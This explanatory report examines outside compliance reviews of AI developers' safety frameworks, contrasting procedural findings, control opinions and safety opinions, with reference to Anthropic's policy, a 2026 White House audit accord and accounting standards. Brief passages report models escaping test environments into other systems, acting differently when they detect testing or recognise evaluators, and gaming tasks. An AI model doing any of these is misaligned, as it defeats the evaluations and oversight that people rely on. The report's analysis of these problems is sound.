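# Reports on AI developers' safety processes that give no opinion on safety

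## What these reports are and why AI companies are being asked for them

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and limit severe risks from those models, such as help with making biological weapons. A company can hire an outside person or firm to check whether it followed its own framework, and can then publish the findings. In this check, called a compliance review, the reviewer can find that the company took every step it had promised without giving any view on whether the company's models are safe.

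Readers of such a report can easily mix up three questions:

1. Did the company do what it said it would do?
2. Do the company's controls work? (A control is a step that a company takes to prevent or catch a failure, such as a required sign-off or a review of alerts.)
3. Is the AI system safe?

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a senior safety officer will approve the test results before each model goes on sale. It releases four models in a year. The reviewer asks for the four approval forms, finds that each was signed and dated before the release, and reports exactly that. The company did what it said, but the officer might have received each two-hundred-page set of results an hour before launch and never refused one, in which case the approval step exists but doesn't stop anything. Even if the officer is careful and once held a model back for a month, so that the control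 works, the model may still be dangerous because the testers looked for the wrong thing, set the pass mark too low, or had no test for the danger that matters.

Mondaq's *The Difference Between An AI Control And A Description Of One* separates the stated control, the mechanism that makes it operate and the evidence that it did operate. In one of its examples, a company's policy calls for approval but its workflow makes approval automatic. Auditors have long made a similar distinction between a control's design (would this step catch the failure if people carried it out?), its implementation (does the step exist?) and its operating effectiveness (did it work over the period in question?). A reviewer could answer yes to all three questions without establishing that the model is safe, since a company only builds controls against failures it has thought of.

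### The parts of a report

Accountants developed the form of these reports long before anyone wanted one about AI, and the parts are much the same for any subject. The company is responsible for the thing under review and usually pays for the work. The reviewer does the checking and signs the report. The intended users are the people the reviewer writes for, who may rely on the result. They could be a few directors or anyone who reads the report. The subject is what the reviewer checks, within stated limits. In the example above, it is the approvals for four releases in one year. The criteria are the stated standard the reviewer checks the subject against, here the sentence in the framework about the safety officer. The reviewer gives the users the result in a closing statement at the end.

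That statement may contain findings or an opinion. A finding is the factual result of one procedure, for example that of four approval forms the reviewer inspected, three were dated before the release and one was dated two days after it. The late form is an exception, meaning a tested case in which the company did not follow the control or commitment. An opinion is an overall judgement of whether something meets the criteria, for example that the company complied with its approval rule in all important respects. To give that opinion, the reviewer has to decide how serious one late form in four is. A reviewer who reports only findings leaves that decision to the reader. Accountants have a type of engagement for this, called agreed-upon procedures, in which the reviewer carries out listed steps and reports the result of each.

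A safety opinion is a reviewer's overall judgement that an AI system is acceptably safe. An opinion that a company complied with its safety framework can sound very similar, especially in a headline, but it covers only whether the company followed that framework.

The criteria also need scrutiny, because a reviewer of compliance with a safety framework measures the company against its own promises, whereas a financial auditor uses accounting rules that other people wrote. A developer that promised little will comply easily, while one with a demanding framework may have exceptions in its report even though it does more for safety.

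### Anthropic's promise of a procedural review

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made one early promise of such a review. In September 2023 it published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy centered on commitments to put stricter safeguards in place if a model passed a certain level of dangerous capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

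In version 2 of the policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, Anthropic promised to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review was to focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which clearly describes the purpose of a report that gives no opinion on safety.

Anthropic also looked back at its own first year under the policy, and its results show what an outside reviewer might have found. In the public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

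- It finished its most recent round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the tasks in its test of model autonomy without updating the policy, which on one reading it should have done.
- Some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer.
- In one area the testers had not designed their tests to establish the sixfold margin for further scaling that the policy mentioned.

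The four exceptions are not equally serious. The three-day delay was probably only a technical breach. Weak techniques for drawing out a model's abilities matter more, because testers who underestimate what a model can do may also underestimate the danger. A bare count of exceptions would hide this difference. Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk, which is a safety judgement by the company about its own lapses. A reviewer asked to check only procedures would have listed the lapses without that judgement.

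Anthropic's remedy was to lengthen the testing interval from three months to six, saying that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That is a reasonable argument, but a company that writes its own criteria can eliminate an exception by relaxing the rule. A reader who compares one year's report with the next therefore needs to know whether the company changed its conduct or its criteria.

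It is less clear what became of the promise of a yearly outside review. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In the post introducing it, Anthropic (2026) described outside review of something different, the company's Risk Reports. Anthropic undertook to publish these every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place and how high the overall risk is. In certain circumstances, outside experts will read a report with little or nothing removed and publicly review the company's "reasoning, analysis, and decision-making". They would be examining the substance of the report, so their review could come close to a safety opinion. When the post appeared, Anthropic's models did not yet require such a review, though the company was running pilots. Version 3.2, in April 2026, allowed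 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects members of Anthropic's board, to request a review and approve the reviewers.

The post on version 3.0 does not mention the yearly procedural review. That omission does not cancel the commitment, but Anthropic has since replaced the text that contained it, so the current policy would need to be checked before treating the commitment as still in force.

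Version 2 and its minor revisions were in force for sixteen months, long enough for at least one yearly review to fall due. Anthropic's log of changes, which has entries up to 26 May 2026, lists the 2024 self-review but no outside compliance review, so it gives outsiders no example to judge by. An outside review may have taken place without being logged.

The rewrite also changed what a reviewer could check. Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as public targets "rather than being hard commitments", and grades its own progress. A reviewer can establish whether Anthropic published the roadmap and the grades, but will find it harder to record an exception against a goal the company never committed to reaching.

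### The White House accord

In September 2026 outside checks on AI companies became, at least on paper, an industry-wide commitment. In the months before, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed that their models reached beyond test environments, in several cases into other organisations' systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connects those disclosures with the accord's language on hacking. There was also political pressure. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who back stricter limits on AI. Until then, the Trump administration had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development.

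On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* explains that "super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The executives were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

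The text fits on one page, apart from the signatures. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces its main clauses, under which each company commits to four layers of "controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its developer meant it to have) around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems.
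2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

The outside auditor only has to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The auditor need not check whether the company kept every promise in its published framework, or judge whether a model is safe to release.

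The word "intended" also matters a great deal, because the company decides what is intended. Suppose a developer intends its monitoring staff to review one in every hundred sessions in which a model has internet access, and they do. The monitoring operates as intended, although nobody reviews the other ninety-nine. An auditor could honestly report a clean result, and the accord contains no standard for calling one in a hundred too few.

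The accord also doesn't set a level of risk that a model must stay below. According to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, it has no detailed technical standards for what an auditor must test, and no penalties, supervising agency or certification process. Business Standard adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. The accord is voluntary for now, though Trump called it "morally binding".

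Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, has objected that the signatories left open who may act as an auditor and what independence requires. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also warns that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement when major risks fall outside an assessment's scope. Schellman sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it. Her objection is still valid, because the text of the four layers defines neither who may audit nor what independence requires.

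The four layers specify only the board committee as a recipient of the auditor's reports, and they include no duty to publish. Yet the signatories expected the arrangement to reassure a far wider audience. According to The Tribune, the declared aim is for companies, customers and the public to have confidence that the *technology* is operating as intended, which is a larger claim than saying that the controls are operating as intended. Zuckerberg also moved from the controls to the technology in a post that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

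The accord came without dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish. The order is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor could accept the job without knowing the criteria.

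The White House's description of the December meeting also made the auditor's purpose unclear. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes it as saying that the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring model safety may be the job of the internal team alone, as it is in Stan's table of commitments, but the title of Stan's article gives that job to the auditors. The confusion dates from 30 September, the day after the signing, when Eastland reported that Trump had endorsed outside auditors to assess the safety of AI systems. The four layers do not give an auditor that task. An auditor who does what the signatories wrote down will report on controls, though many readers will expect a verdict on safety.

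## Deciding whether to withhold a judgement on safety

Whoever commissions an outside check on an AI developer first has to decide whether to ask for a safety opinion, before choosing a reviewer or tests. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, so the company makes that decision.

Anthropic has decided not to ask for a judgement on safety in its yearly compliance review. It kept its commitment to the review when it rewrote its policy. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company still commits to commissioning a third-party review roughly once a year that focuses on procedure rather than outcomes.

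### The argument for withholding

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. To give an opinion, a reviewer has to compare something with suitable criteria, using evidence good enough to support the comparison.
2. Nobody has settled the criteria for an acceptably safe AI model.
3. The main evidence comes from testing models, and test results are a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere.
4. A reviewer who gave a safety opinion today would therefore be putting a professional signature on something close to a guess.
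5. A reviewer can already check whether a company followed its own procedures, so it should do that and leave the opinion out.

The need for criteria and evidence comes from accounting. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements, requires a reviewer to gather enough evidence of sufficient quality to conclude how well the subject meets the criteria. A reviewer who can't do this must decline to give a conclusion or leave the job, unless adding a reservation to the conclusion would be enough. IRBA's *SAAEPS 1* (2018), guidance from South Africa's audit regulator on sustainability reports, helps reviewers establish whether the subject is appropriate and the criteria suitable before they accept an engagement.

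Suitable criteria for AI safety are hard to find. Aviation and nuclear power have explicit numerical limits on risk, but AI developers' frameworks typically don't, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve frameworks and found none that stated how much risk the company would accept in terms of both the severity and the probability of harm. xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A reviewer asked whether a model is acceptably safe would have to choose between these very different thresholds and then make up an acceptable probability.

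Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, and that different parties may have very different views of what good risk assessment is.

The other difficulty is knowing how much test results show. In September 2026 Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told reporters for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it was "very difficult" to make sure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She expects results to vary more as testers move from a single model to a whole system, and then to several AI agents working together. A safety opinion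 would often need to cover these systems and groups of agents, because they are what people use.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an experiment that the nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August 2026. The researchers gave models the same tasks but varied who was supposedly asking. The effects were small on average, but with employees of AI labs, the models tended to give more cautious answers, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in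 newer models, and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

A small average effect doesn't invalidate every test result, but a reviewer giving a safety opinion has to consider rare and serious failures, and can't easily tell which results the effect has distorted. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt is unconvinced, because sampling doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

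Some weaknesses in the evidence are easier to fix. A better contract, for example, would solve the problem of too little testing time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, but under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary.

The people who describe these limits still value the results. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that the results are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they aren't doing it for a very long-term goal. So the state of testing is a good reason to refuse to call a model safe overall, but a weaker reason to refuse every judgement. A reviewer could still judge whether a company's evidence supports its claim about one danger.

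Facts about process are much easier to establish. *ISRS 4400 (Revised), Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements*, an international standard for findings-only work, covers non-financial subjects as well as financial ones. The American equivalent is *AT Section 201* from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of listed companies. One of its examples of a suitable procedure is to inspect the dates on a sample of shipping documents to see whether any fall after a certain day. A reviewer could do the same with test reports and release dates. Reviewers should not agree to procedures so subjective that people might interpret them differently, which would exclude a question like "was the testing thorough?"

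Withholding an opinion on safety may also bring in reviewers who would otherwise refuse the work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of possible reviewer. It rated the Big Four accounting firms high on experience of compliance reviews and low on knowledge of advanced AI, and gave specialist AI evaluation firms the opposite ratings. The Big Four are therefore well placed to check a developer's safety process but badly placed to judge its models. The paper also called it unclear whether they would want this work, partly because of the possible risk to their reputations. It's plausible that they would be more willing if they didn't have to vouch for a model's safety, since they would have less to fear, but this is a guess about how the firms would behave.

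Reviewing a developer's safety processes could improve safety even if the reviewers give no opinion on it. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers.

### The argument against withholding

A report can accurately establish that a company followed its safety framework, but this matters little if the framework is weak. Homewood and colleagues, who favour compliance reviews, distinguish them from adequacy reviews, which examine whether a framework and the way the company carries it out are enough to deal with the risks.

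Stelling and colleagues applied this objection to an older version of Anthropic's policy, but the relevant promise is the same today. They credited Anthropic for committing to a yearly outside review, but noted that the review covers only procedure, so it doesn't assess the risks or whether the controls work. Commenting on G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, they similarly noted that internal audits of compliance with a policy don't establish whether the controls work.

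The objection would matter less if the frameworks were strong. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers updated frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and concludes that they "have weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds or don't make clear who has the authority to decide. Many contain phrases like "may consider", which a company can satisfy by doing almost nothing. The older Anthropic policy had a clause under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic had used that clause, a reviewer could have recorded full compliance while the safeguards got weaker.

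Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the fullest case for giving a judgement. People outside an AI company bear much of the risk from its models but can't see how the company tests and protects them. Publishing everything wouldn't help enough, because many of the details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. Someone independent therefore has to see the secret material, work out what it means and publish a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Without that, a careless developer can make similar claims to a careful one while spending less on precautions.

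On this view, a reviewer who publishes only findings leaves the interpretation to people who cannot do it. This objection looks stronger given the PCAOB standard's reason for leaving out an opinion, which is that the report's users agreed to the procedures, understand their own needs best, and take responsibility for whether the procedures are sufficient. A bank that wants a borrower's invoices checked can take on that responsibility, but a member of the public reading about a developer's biology tests had no part in choosing them.

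Even when a reviewer declines to judge safety, the developer judges it every time it releases a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. They use much of the same imperfect evidence that is supposed to make an outside opinion impossible. If the reviewer gives no opinion on safety, readers get only the company's.

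An outsider can't tell from a missing opinion alone why it is missing. A reviewer who tried to reach a conclusion and failed has to disclose that, which is informative. But if the company never asked for a conclusion, it may have thought one was impossible or expected an unwelcome answer.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a sound conclusion is hard to reach. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the company's overall risk. The auditor might confirm that the main product is well controlled but miss a research model that staff use internally with much wider permissions. Or the public service might be well defended while the training systems are not, so that a thief could copy the model and run it without the product's safeguards. Such errors are a serious problem for anyone who treats a clean compliance report as a verdict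 on the company, and just as serious for a safety opinion about a single model.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine the company as a whole and use one of four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence their conclusion deserves. They concede that auditors can't yet deliver the two highest levels, and that audits need meaningful standards to audit against. Hardly anyone thinks a reviewer can give strong assurance about AI safety today, so the dispute is only over whether a modest, clearly labelled judgement is better than none. One example of such a judgement is a review by the evaluation nonprofit METR of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first audits at the lowest level. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and have a stake in the growth of this kind of work, but the argument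 about who can interpret the evidence doesn't depend on that.

### Full compliance with a weak framework

A hypothetical example helps test both arguments. A developer promises in its framework to apply extra safeguards to any model that scores 80% or more on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens. Independent biosecurity specialists would set the threshold nearer 50%. The developer's new model scores 62%. Staff run the test on time, and the safety officer checks the result and signs the form. The company then releases the model without extra safeguards, having kept every promise in its framework.

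This failure is realistic. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could score well even if its thresholds were too high to catch dangerous capabilities before release, because they checked whether the developer had made commitments and not how good those commitments were.

Here is what a reader would get from each kind of report:

| Kind of report | What the reviewer might write | What the reader learns about the 80% threshold |
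|---|---|---|
| Findings only | The company ran the test nine days before release and recorded a score of 62% against a threshold of 80%. The officer signed the form before release. No exceptions. | That it exists, and how close the model came. |
| Opinion on controls | The company's testing and approval controls operated effectively throughout the year. | That the company would probably have caught a model that reached it. |
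| Safety opinion | The model is not acceptably safe without extra safeguards, because a score of 62% already indicates a serious danger. | That it is too high. |

The findings-only report is useful here only because the reviewer printed both numbers, 62% and 80%. A biosecurity specialist who saw them side by side could object publicly the same day. If the reviewer had written only "no exceptions", or the company had removed the figures before publication, the specialist would have had no basis for an objection.

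An opinion on controls gives the reader more confidence in the company's procedures but no more information about the threshold. It could mislead more, since it sounds like stronger praise. The result depends largely on the control's stated aim. If the aim is to hold back models that score 80% or more, the control passes. If the aim is to keep dangerous models from being released, the reviewer has to ask whether 80% is the right threshold, which is close to giving an opinion on safety. Under the White House accord, the test is whether controls operate "as intended", so a company is free to choose the easier aim.

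Only the safety opinion directly addresses the problem. To give it, the reviewer needs a standard other than the company's and good reason to believe that a model scoring 62% on this test is dangerous outside it. Another reviewer might disagree in good faith. A reviewer without the expertise to question the company's threshold might adopt it and declare the model safe. That would be the worst result, because readers would have an expert's assurance of something false.

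The case supports giving a safety opinion when a competent reviewer with independent criteria is available. Otherwise, a developer can reasonably withhold the opinion, provided the reviewer publishes the thresholds and results and somebody else examines whether the framework is good enough, which a compliance review does not test.

Anthropic's policy partly has both halves. Outside reviewers of its Risk Reports are to comment on the overall level of risk and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including concerns about how Anthropic treated them. But the company must arrange such a review only in two situations. One is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, in which case the review may be private. The other is when a report covers a model that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information a reader would need to judge the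 risk. The made-up pathogen model wouldn't meet the second condition on its test score alone. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it.

### Requiring the reviewer to report serious danger

A compromise would let the reviewer withhold an opinion on safety but require it to report any serious danger it came across. Suppose that the reviewer of the pathogen model, while looking for the date on the test report, finds a memo in which the company's own biologist warns that a score of 62% is already dangerous. The memo has nothing to do with the listed procedures, so under the narrowest terms the reviewer could ignore it and sign a clean report, which very few people would defend. Under a duty to report danger, the reviewer would have to disclose the warning but would not have to decide whether the biologist was right.

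Under the PCAOB standard, an accountant and client may agree in advance, in their engagement letter, on the accountant's responsibilities for matters learned outside the agreed procedures.

The duty would catch less than one might expect. A reviewer doing agreed procedures does not have to look for further evidence, so finding the memo is partly luck. If nobody had written a memo, an accountant would probably see 62% against a threshold of 80% and move on. The duty might also make the reviewer less likely to find anything. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees already withhold information from reviewers because they fear retaliation or breaching their contracts. They also warn that evidence that a company knew about a harm and did not respond could help to establish negligence in court. A company worried about creating such evidence might show its reviewer fewer documents.

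If readers know that the reviewer had to report serious dangers, and the report contains none, they will conclude that the reviewer saw none. That is very close to writing "nothing came to my attention", a form of reassurance that the PCAOB standard forbids in findings-only reports. The reviewer would have implied a weak safety opinion without having done the work to support it.

The duty is still worth having, because a reviewer who conceals a grave danger does more damage than one who gives some readers slightly too much comfort. "Serious danger" is too vague for a reviewer with no AI expertise, so the engagement letter should list events that such a reviewer can recognise, such as a written warning from staff against a release, a test result above the company's own threshold that nobody acted on, or an incident that managers kept from the board. If the reviewer states that it found no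 such event, it should explain next to that statement that it did not search for dangers and may not have been able to recognise one.

The letter should also specify whom the reviewer tells. Immediate publication could cause harm if, for example, the problem is an unfixed way around the model's safeguards. The reviewer could tell the board at once and the public after a fixed number of days, leaving out details of the weakness if necessary, but the company should not be able to remove the statement that there was a warning.

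## Choosing the kind of report

A developer that doesn't want a safety opinion may still want an opinion about something else. Anthropic has promised a yearly review focused on procedure, and the companies that signed the White House accord have promised an outside assessment of whether their controls operate as intended. Neither commitment specifies the form of the report, so a company could ask for a list of findings with no opinion, an opinion on whether it kept its promises, an opinion on its controls, or a certificate.

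A report that gives no opinion on safety can still give an opinion on the developer's safety processes. For example, an accountant can conclude that the developer's release approvals worked all year, and take full professional responsibility for that conclusion, without having a view on whether the released models were safe.

### Findings with no conclusion

IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020), usually called ISRS 4400, sets the international rules for agreed-upon procedures, the kind of engagement that reports only findings. Before accepting the work, the reviewer must expect to get the necessary information and must be able to describe the steps and results objectively. The client must acknowledge that the steps suit the engagement's purpose.

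A reviewer who knows of facts suggesting that the steps don't suit the purpose has to turn down the work. One warning sign the IAASB lists is that somebody chose the steps to bias the readers' decisions. For example, a developer might ask for checks on the six promises it knows it kept and leave out the seventh. Another is that an assurance engagement, in which the reviewer does reach a conclusion, might serve the readers better. This second sign is a problem for a public report, since a conclusion would serve most of the public better. The reviewer could avoid the problem by defining the purpose narrowly, for example as helping the board determine whether staff followed the approval rule, but the report would then be less useful to anyone outside the board.

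The reviewer must state in the report that the work is not an assurance engagement and that they therefore express no opinion or assurance conclusion. They must also state that they take no view on whether the steps were appropriate, and warn that further steps might have revealed other matters. The client is responsible for the choice of steps, and readers draw their own conclusions.

Under ISRS 4400, the reviewer doesn't always have to be independent of the company. The international ethics code for accountants requires objectivity in this work but has no independence rules for it, although a law or contract may add some. The report must state whether any such rules apply. IAASB notes that if the reviewer also audits the company's accounts, readers may wrongly assume that the auditor's independence rules cover the findings too.

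American rules are stricter about independence, but there are two sets, and they differ greatly in how they treat the public. PCAOB's *AT Section 201 Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* preserves a text that took effect in 2001. Under this standard, only the users named in a report may use it. They must agree to the steps and take responsibility for whether those steps are sufficient, so the reviewer would ordinarily get an acknowledgement from each of them. Anyone added later normally has to acknowledge the same things in writing. A developer could not collect acknowledgements from everyone who might read a report on its website.

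The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which wrote the 2001 text, has replaced its own version with AT-C section 215. A 2019 revision allowed reports for general use and required no one but the client to acknowledge that the steps are appropriate. An accountant who checks a safety framework at a developer's request would ordinarily work under the AICPA's rules, so a findings-only report for the public is possible in the United States.

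| | ISRS 4400 (Revised) | PCAOB AT 201 | AICPA AT-C 215 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the choice of steps? | The client | The named users | The client |
| Must the reviewer be independent? | Only if a law, contract or other rule requires it | Yes | Yes |
| May the public use the report? | Yes, unless the reviewer restricts it | No | Yes, unless the reviewer restricts it |

Publishing a report may be unwise even when it is allowed. Under ISRS 4400, the reviewer may consider restricting a report when outsiders are especially likely to misunderstand it, and most readers of a report about AI safety procedures are such outsiders.

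A reviewer who follows a list of steps may still learn of a problem outside those steps. Under the PCAOB standard, an accountant who learns by other means of a matter that significantly contradicts the subject of the report, such as a serious weakness in a company's internal controls, should include it. This rule would probably cover an email showing that someone had backdated an approval form, but probably not a biologist's warning that the company's danger threshold is too high, because the warning doesn't contradict the finding that the safety officer signed the form.

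The PCAOB standard also lets a client ask to change an engagement into agreed-upon procedures before the accountant has finished. A developer could abuse this by commissioning an opinion and, if it seemed to be going badly, asking for a list of findings instead. The accountant has to find the request reasonable, for example because circumstances changed or the client misunderstood the original service, and should think hard about agreeing if the original work is nearly complete. But an accountant who agrees should not mention the original engagement in the new report, so readers would have no way of knowing that the developer had first ordered an opinion. A developer can protect itself from suspicion of having switched by announcing the kind of report when it hires the reviewer.

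### An opinion on whether the company kept its promises

A reviewer who works under the international standard ISAE 3000 does reach a conclusion, and the client chooses between two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, then states that, in the reviewer's opinion, the company complied with its framework in all material respects. For limited assurance, the reviewer does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest that the company had failed to comply.

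A developer might promise that a safety officer will approve test results before each release. For limited assurance, a reviewer might ask the officer how approvals work and read a few of the approval forms. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer might compile a separate list of releases from the engineering records, in case the company's own list is incomplete, and compare the date on each form with the creation date recorded by the computer.

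American accountants call these two services by other names. In the PCAOB text, an "examination" leads to an opinion and a "review" leads to limited assurance. A compliance review of an AI developer may not be a "review" in this sense, so readers have to look for the level of assurance rather than rely on the title.

In a findings-only report, the PCAOB standard forbids the reassurance that "nothing came to light." A reviewer may give it in a limited assurance report because the reviewer chose the work to support that conclusion. In agreed-upon procedures, the client may have chosen steps that were unlikely to reveal anything.

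The reviewer must be independent, and the intended users can include the public. Those users need access to the criteria, which could be a problem for the companies that signed the accord, because their minimum standards for controls are to be internal. The public would find it nearly impossible to interpret an opinion that a company met standards it keeps secret.

Accounting firms already sell this kind of work. In July 2025 PwC UK (2025) launched a service that includes formal independent assurance over AI controls, separate from its existing advice on managing AI risks. A developer that buys both from the same firm should expect questions about the firm's independence.

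"Reasonable assurance" describes only how strong the evidence is for the reviewer's conclusion, but in this field it sounds like a judgment about how dangerous the AI is.

### An opinion on controls

SOC 2 is the AICPA's form of report for companies that handle other people's data or run systems for them. An accountant gives an opinion on the company's description of a system and on its controls, using criteria for up to five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 opinion covers whether the controls were well designed on a single date. A Type 2 opinion also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and the report lists the accountant's tests and their results.

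The evaluation nonprofit METR has published an example about itself, a *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* in which the accounting firm Insight Assurance examined the platform METR uses to test AI models. The opinion covers only the security category, and only on 1 August 2025. Insight Assurance concluded that METR had described the platform fairly and had designed its controls suitably. It did not test whether the controls operated effectively or whether Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, had the necessary controls of its own, and the conclusion about design depends on both.

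One of METR's controls is a quarterly review of who has access to its systems. A Type 1 report requires only that such a review would catch people who shouldn't have access. For a Type 2 report, the accountant would ask for evidence that staff carried out the reviews during the period, and a missed review would be an exception.

The opinion leaves a lot out. For instance, METR excluded the separate environments where its developers try things out. More importantly, Insight Assurance didn't consider whether METR's tests of AI models are any good, let alone whether the models are safe, and even an evaluator that protects its data perfectly could run useless tests.

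The report is for people with enough knowledge to understand it, such as METR's management, business partners and informed regulators. Insight Assurance warns that nobody else should use it, but METR has published it on its website, where anyone can read it. The restriction limits who may rely on the report, but other readers may still be impressed by it. Accountants can also issue a shorter report for general readers, called SOC 3, which leaves out the detailed tests and results.

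SOC 2 is a useful model for the outside assessment of controls under the White House accord. A list of findings wouldn't quite meet the accord's commitment, because it would leave the assessment to the reader. A Type 1 report wouldn't either, because it covers only the design of controls. The closest match is an opinion like the one in a Type 2 report, with criteria written for AI controls instead of the usual ones.

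That would take time. If a company's new controls start on 1 February 2027 and the accountant wants to see six months of operation, the period ends in late July and the report comes out after that. METR's report needed no period of operation, and Insight Assurance still signed it four and a half months after the date it covers. If an accord company publishes a report next spring, the report will probably give an opinion on design only, unless it covers controls that were already running.

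The rules for these reports are also changing. The AICPA has proposed an update of the SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It is separately revising its standards for examinations and reviews. Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* places the discussion of comment letters on that project in August, with final approval still to come. A company that signs an engagement letter this winter should specify which version of the criteria and standards the accountant will use.

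### Certificates

A certificate shows that a company or product met a published standard. Most readers see only the certificate or an announcement of it, so they learn even less about the evidence than they would from an opinion.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its use or development of AI. An accredited certification body checks whether the organisation's system conforms to the standard and, if it does, certifies it. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm accredited to do this work, the American accreditation body ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation only in September 2024. The certificate is evidence that a company has an organised way of identifying and handling AI risks, but it doesn't establish how any particular model behaves.

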